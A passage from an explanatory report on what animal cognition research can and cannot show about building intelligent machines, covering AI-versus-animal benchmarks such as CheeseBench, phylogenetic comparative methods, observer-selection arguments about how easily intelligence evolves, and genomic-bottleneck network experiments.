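Both the winner and an agent that did slightly worse than moving at random used PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Pak and colleagues' artificial chicks also used. The weaker agent did this badly even though it had practised on one version of every task. The training programme and the other adjustments evidently mattered more than the basic method. A researcher who had tried only the standard version might have concluded that PPO can't learn such tasks.

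For comparison, 59 children aged 6 to 10 played four tasks from each level. They did significantly better overall than the top two agents, although those agents beat them at finding food in the open and did about as well at choosing between rewards. The children also had trouble with the levels on hidden objects, quantities and causes.

The children had years of experience with real objects, while the agents started with none, so the comparison is weak evidence of who learns faster. Their visual input also differed. In the current version, people play on a display of 1,200 by 800 pixels, while the agents trained by Voudouris and colleagues saw 64 by 64, less than 1/200 as many pixels. Animals would be a more natural comparison for these tasks. Testing some species in a virtual environment is feasible, since chimpanzees have already learned to find hidden fruit in another virtual world.

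### Language models in rodent experiments

The agents in that table learned mainly or only from simulated arenas, whereas language models have already learned from text. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 language models on nine standard rodent tasks, including finding a platform in a pool of water, pressing a lever for food and moving to another compartment to avoid a shock. Each model was given a map of the apparatus, drawn in text characters, and could move forward, turn or stay still. It had to work out the goal from rewards and penalties.

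| Subject | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rodents (estimated) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with public parameters | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random movements | 38.0% |
| A simple reinforcement learning program | 31.2% |

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. One task is an eight-armed maze like those in which mice trained their working memory, but with food in only four arms. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, and no model with public parameters got above 10%. On the shock task, the simple program scored 100% and one Qwen model 95%, but most of the leading commercial models scored between 10% and 40%. Bugaud suggests they were too cautious about acting early.

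The evidence that the best models outperform rodents is weaker than it looks in the table. Bugaud showed each task in three views and counted only a model's best view. The commercial models mostly had ten trials per view, so picking the best one raises their scores partly by luck. A model with a true success rate of 80% in all three views would score about 90% on average. With only the standard view from above, scores fall by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could put even Claude Opus 4.7 below the rodents.

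The rodent figures are also rough. Bugaud estimated them from published learning curves, and they describe animals at the end of training, while the models' scores include their first attempts, which puts the models at a disadvantage. For the shock task, the rodent figure of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill; inactive rats scored about 53%.

The text map also changes what some tasks measure. A rodent in the pool can't see the platform, so it has to learn the platform's location from landmarks. On the map, a symbol marks the platform, and a program that heads for any visible goal scored 100%. A language model could succeed in the same way without spatial learning.

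The models' only feedback was reward, but they also had instructions to maximise reward, repeat what worked, keep track of their position and test hypotheses. The instructions didn't explain the individual tasks. A rat gets no such advice, and experimenters have to motivate it with food, water or something unpleasant.

As with the card-sorting test, the training text may be a bigger problem, because a model may have already learned from it not to return to an empty arm of the eight-armed maze. Bugaud reports no check for this. One could test the model on invented tasks with the same logic but an unfamiliar layout and different rules about where food appears. If the model did well on the standard maze from the first trial but learned the invented tasks slowly, it probably relied on its training text in the standard maze.

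The software around the model also affects its performance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded in 52% of trials when it chose four moves at a time, but in only 20% when it had to choose 16. It scored 57% when it was given only its latest observation and action, and 27% when it was given the last ten. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only 15 trials per task, but both differences are larger than the gap between the best models and the rodents.

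### How the format affects mice

The format of a task can affect animals even more. The mice that Carvalho and Lampinen describe needed 10,000 trials to do moderately well at a two-choice task but only about ten rewards to learn a maze. If each reward counts as one trial, they learned the maze about 1,000 times faster. If the two-choice task rewarded every correct answer, the mice earned at least 5,000 rewards in it, so the difference in rewards is still more than 500-fold.

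The comparison isn't exact, because a mouse can learn the layout of a maze while exploring, before it finds any reward. The maze also resembles a burrow, and mice evolved to navigate burrows. A two-choice task often requires them to connect an arbitrary signal with an arbitrary action, which is much less natural for a mouse to learn.

Suppose a machine needs 1,000 trials to learn either task. Researchers who used only the two-choice task would conclude that the machine learns ten times faster than a mouse, while those who used only the maze would conclude that it learns 100 times more slowly. They could avoid this mistake by giving both learners several versions of each task and comparing how much each change in format affects each learner.

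## When can evidence about animals be carried over to machines?

Matched tests can show whether an animal and a machine have the same ability, but not whether the same conditions would produce it in both. Crows' flexibility might come from something that would help any learner, or from something that matters only to an animal that must find its own food. Four tests help distinguish these possibilities.

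1. The condition recurs in lineages that became flexible separately. Apes, crows and parrots all have many forebrain neurons, but only mammals have a six-layered cortex, so neuron number is the better candidate.
2. Changing the condition changes general ability. Researchers bred guppies for larger brains, and the females then adapted better when the rewarded colour changed.
3. The mechanism doesn't depend on something only organisms have. If a long childhood helps because parents supply energy for a growing brain, it has no counterpart in a machine. If it helps because the young have time to explore, it might.
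4. Observation selection didn't produce the result. This is a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Our ancestors cooked meat and became generally intelligent, but only descendants of a successful lineage can ask about it, so our own case can't show how often cooking has that effect.

A condition that fails the first test may still have mattered in one lineage. Experiments on living animals show only what a condition does now, and *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* warns that natural selection may have worked differently in the past. When long-lived animals already survive very well, surviving slightly better adds little to their success. A field study might therefore find that intelligence hardly improves survival, even if that benefit was why it first evolved.

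Differences between people can show that some conditions aren't necessary for intelligence. Han and colleagues point out that most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain, but some use the right half with no apparent loss. Children who lose half of the brain to epilepsy surgery can develop close to normally. Human intelligence therefore doesn't require left-sided language or two working halves of the brain, and we have no reason to expect a machine to need their equivalents.

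Establishing that a condition recurs is harder, because animals that behave alike may not think alike. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions a common assumption in comparative psychology, that distant lineages evolved the same general solutions much as birds and bats evolved wings. Bird and bat wings differ in structure, but both produce lift, so an engineer could learn about lift from either. Nobody has yet identified a similar shared principle behind intelligence in different lineages.

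### Why related species are not separate data points

*Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* explains that cognition leaves no direct fossil record, so biologists have to infer its history by comparing living species. But close relatives resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits. Suppose one ancestral crow species evolved a large brain and a talent for solving problems, and forty living species inherited both. Biologists surveying them would find forty species with both traits, although the traits arose together only once.

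The following numbers are invented.

| Species | Brain size | Problem-solving score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow A | 12 | 78 |
| Crow B | 10 | 82 |
| Pigeon A | 4 | 38 |
| Pigeon B | 2 | 42 |

Across the four species, brain size and score correlate at 0.94, but within each pair, the species with the larger brain did slightly worse. The correlation comes entirely from the gap between crows and pigeons, which could have arisen just once, for a reason unrelated to brain size.

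The method of independent contrasts analyses the differences between relatives instead of each species' own values. Four species give three differences: one between the crows, one between the pigeons, and one between the averages of the two groups. If a trait changes in small random steps, a pattern called Brownian motion, the expected squared difference between two lineages grows in proportion to the time they have spent apart. The method therefore scales each difference:

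$$c = \frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two values, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the lengths of the branches that lead to them from their common ancestor. If each pair split 5 million years ago and the two groups split 80 million years ago, the denominator is $\sqrt{10}$ for each pair and $\sqrt{155}$ for the groups. The two long branches add up to 150 million years, and the method adds 5 million because each pair's ancestral value is only an estimate, averaged from living species. When we calculate the correlation from the three contrasts, it falls from 0.94 to 0.11.

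*Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* lists the main assumptions behind this method: the family tree has the right shape and branch lengths, and the model of how the traits evolved is correct. It adds that researchers often don't check such assumptions properly.

A newer method, phylogenetic generalized least squares, is less rigid. *RUNX2 tandem repeats and the evolution of facial length in placental mammals* describes a version with an extra parameter, λ, which researchers estimate from the data. When λ is 0, ancestry makes no difference, and when λ is 1, traits follow Brownian motion exactly. In the example, the two crows shared 75 of the 80 million years since the groups split, so the expected correlation between the chance variation in their traits is 0.94 if λ is 1, 0.47 if λ is 0.5, and 0 if λ is 0. *Assessing the Goodness of Fit of Phylogenetic Comparative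 Methods* describes another version, in which extreme values tend to return towards an optimum.

These corrections stop researchers from counting one origin many times, but they can't increase the number of independent origins or separate causes that always evolved together. If every fruit-eating lineage also lived in large groups, researchers couldn't tell from a family tree which of the two mattered.

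### Our own existence as evidence

Ngo's essay on easy and hard paths argues that our existence shows that general intelligence can evolve, but not that it is likely to. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) makes the same argument in more detail. It argues that whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$, everyone able to ask how likely this is will find that evolution produced their ancestors.

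This problem affects all evidence from our ancestry. If human intelligence needed a nervous system, we would find nervous systems in our past however unlikely they were to evolve. But people could have existed without clever crows or octopuses, so those animals are better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom report that our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million.

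Even these lineages are not fully independent of ours. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally old and obscure feature may have made large brains possible, and that feature may have arisen by extraordinary luck. Ngo gives sexual selection as an example of an ancient condition that might matter. Other animals share it with us, but a machine's training environment would lack it unless someone added it.

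In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for clever octopuses, crows and elephants. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system. Second, intelligence like these animals' may evolve easily, but with a hard step between it and ours. Third, the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, and we see its descendants only because no other kind leads to observers. The first explanation would give engineers the most reason for optimism. If the third is right, even many examples of clever animals would be little evidence about how easily intelligence can be built.

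### An example with invented numbers

Suppose flexible problem-solving arises in each lineage with probability 0.5 if it is easy to evolve and 0.05 if it is hard. Biologists examine ten lineages besides our own and find it in three. If $p$ is the probability for each lineage, the probability of this result is

$$\binom{10}{3}p^3(1-p)^7$$

The probability of this result is 11.7% if flexible problem-solving is easy and 1.05% if it is hard, so the result favours "easy" by about 11 to 1.

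None of the ten lineages has reached human-level intelligence. Under the same two probabilities, the chance of this is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, if such intelligence is easy to evolve and $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, if it is hard. This favours "hard" by about 600 to 1. The two results don't conflict, because crow-level flexibility could be easy to evolve and human-level intelligence hard.

The figure of 600 to 1 assumes that we could have found other species at our level. Shulman and Bostrom object that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. People have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species always blocks the rest, it will find no equals, however easily intelligence evolves. Ngo makes the same point by noting that if elephants had reached our level first, they would be wondering why primates hadn't.

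We can calculate how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the first species always shuts out the others. The evidence then favours "hard" by a ratio of

$$\frac{q+(1-q)\,0.95^{10}}{q+(1-q)\,0.5^{10}}$$

The ratio is about 600 when $q$ is 0, about 6 when $q$ is 0.1, and 1.6 when $q$ is 0.5. So even a modest suspicion that the first species excludes the others removes most of the evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve.

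Being first doesn't affect the figure of 11 to 1 in this way, because crows can be flexible without having been first. But the figure is very sensitive to shared ancestry. If two of the three flexible lineages inherited their ability from one flexible ancestor, there are only two separate origins among nine lineages. The ratio then drops to about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence, so one mistake about the family tree can matter more than several new experiments.

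### Does it matter that we exist, and when?

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some kind. The self-indication assumption adds that we should favour theories on which more observers exist. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, of which 500 produce an intelligent species if intelligence evolves easily and 5 do if it doesn't. With self-sampling alone, our existence favours neither theory, because on both theories every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. With self-indication added, our existence favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily by 100 to 1.

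Self-indication can outweigh almost any biological evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, it favours the easy theory by $10^{1000}$ to 1. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. Many people will be suspicious of such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

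With self-sampling, the timing of our evolution is evidence about how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, a species like ours would probably have appeared much earlier. Our late arrival therefore suggests that intelligence usually takes longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

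The same timing also limits how many very improbable steps our evolution can have included. If intelligence requires $n$ such steps in sequence, then among the planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish within a fraction $f$ of the habitable period is about $f^n$. If we finished with a fifth of the period left, $f$ is 0.8. With seven steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as we did, and with thirty steps only about 0.1% would. So our evolution probably didn't depend on dozens of very improbable steps, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one is likely to have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is mildly encouraging for engineers, though even one step could be very hard to reproduce.

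### Energy, genomes and two loops of learning

An animal's intelligence takes energy, and the human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's supply. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an environment can therefore reward intelligence without producing it, if the extra energy needed outweighs the benefit. Developers pay for the electricity a model uses, but they can reward the model for solving problems without making it find its own energy.

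It therefore matters whether a condition made intelligence more useful to animals or easier to sustain. If fruit-eating favoured large brains because fruit is hard to find, developers might learn something about training tasks from it. They would learn very little if fruit only supplied the energy that large brains need.

Animals also have to build their brains from the instructions in a small genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold 6 billion bits. Zador estimates that a full list of the brain's connections would need 37 bits for each of $10^{14}$ connections, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Machines don't have this limit, but Zador suspects that the limit is useful, because wiring rules general enough to fit into a genome may also work well on new problems.

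Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea by using a small network as an artificial genome. Given the labels of two neurons in a larger network, the small network output the strength of the connection between them. It had only 1,973 parameters, but the network it produced had 636,010 and recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any further training. A network of the same size trained in the ordinary way reached about 98%.

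The benefits for new tasks were mixed. A network built this way from digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. The results were better when moving from photographs of objects to house numbers. A network whose first layer came from the artificial genome reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for one with a direct copy of the original layer. But passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers apparently held features useful for many images, while the last ones were specific to the old task.

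Experiments with a simulated running cheetah had a similar result. Networks trained in the ordinary way often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding on the cheetah's back. Those built from an artificial genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. On the original photographs, though, networks built from an artificial genome started out better but didn't learn faster. In the simulation of evolution described at the start of this report, evolution gave no visible head start but made learning about ten times faster. The two experiments used different methods, so it is still unclear which benefit to expect from a real genome.

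Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning that runs over generations, with each animal's own learning as an inner loop. Training a network from random parameters has to do the work of both loops, so we need to know which one an animal finding is about. The comparison of lemur diets is about the outer loop, so the closest machine experiment would change what a network learns from the beginning. The memory training of mice is about the inner loop, so a fair test would give extra memory training to an already capable network. Training a new network only on memory tasks would test a different claim.

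The outer loop also ran on a scale that no experiment can match. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about $10^{25}$ neurons are alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take about $10^{37}$ operations per second. The best supercomputer at the time reached $10^{16}$. Engineers could skip much of this computation, since most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25. If a condition fails to produce general ability in a simulation of a few thousand animals, it may still have done so in a much longer search.

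### Language models learned from people

Language models are poor evidence of independent convergence with brains, because they learned from text that people wrote. Han and colleagues treat language models as a second kind of intelligent system, and compare the separate sets of neurons in brains and models to echolocation in bats and whales. But bats and whales evolved echolocation without learning it from each other.

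Human text could have encouraged the division that Han and colleagues found. People write about arithmetic in textbooks and about one another's feelings in novels, so a model might develop separate neurons because the topics usually appear separately. Han and colleagues think the division prevents interference, and they note that text also mixes kinds of reasoning. To predict a word near the end of a detective story, a model may need logic, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet. Their results fit both explanations.

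The pattern of shared neurons was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between them, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the models aren't independent of one another. They have similar designs and overlapping training text, so they count as fewer than six separate cases, just as the forty species of crow count as fewer than forty. To correct for this as biologists do, researchers would need to know how much text each pair of models shares, but developers seldom publish their training data.

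Language models are still useful as counterexamples to the claim that a learner needs a body to acquire abilities like theirs. But they learned from human text, so they don't show that these abilities would have appeared in a world without bodies.

Systems that learned without human text, such as the DNA model Evo2, are better evidence of convergence. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dobs and colleagues, in which image networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. The human brain also has a specialised area for faces. People still chose the images and the tasks, but the networks couldn't have learned the division from human writing. A stronger test would be to train a large network on varied problems without human text, then check whether it separates social, physical and formal reasoning.

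### Unnecessary conditions can still help

A condition that helped animals may let machines learn faster or from less data, even if machines don't need it. In the experiments modelled on newborn chicks, for example, transformers could match the chicks, but convolutional networks did better. Studies of the visual cortex partly inspired the design of convolutional networks, and Zador points out that research on animal learning also inspired reinforcement learning.

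Zador also makes a stronger claim, that what people call general intelligence is so closely matched to human abilities that only a machine built much like a brain could achieve it. He compares this to flight, where an aeroplane is faster than a bird and goes further but can't dive into water to catch a fish. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since become very good at both without becoming much more like brains, so the strong claim now looks doubtful for intellectual tasks. Zador could reply that the models learned from the products of human brains. The physical skills he mentions, such as building a nest or stalking prey, would be a fairer test because text contains so little information about how to move.

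The weaker claim, that a borrowed condition speeds up learning, needs a different experiment from the claim that it is necessary. Researchers should give two networks the same data, add the condition to one, and measure how much training each needs to reach a set score on unfamiliar tasks. If they compared only final scores, they could miss a benefit like the one Shuvaev and colleagues found, where training took 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. They should also count the computation needed to add the condition. For the handwritten digits, Shuvaev and colleagues had to alternate between training the large network and the small one 500 times, so an artificial genome like this would save computation only if developers reused it for many later networks.
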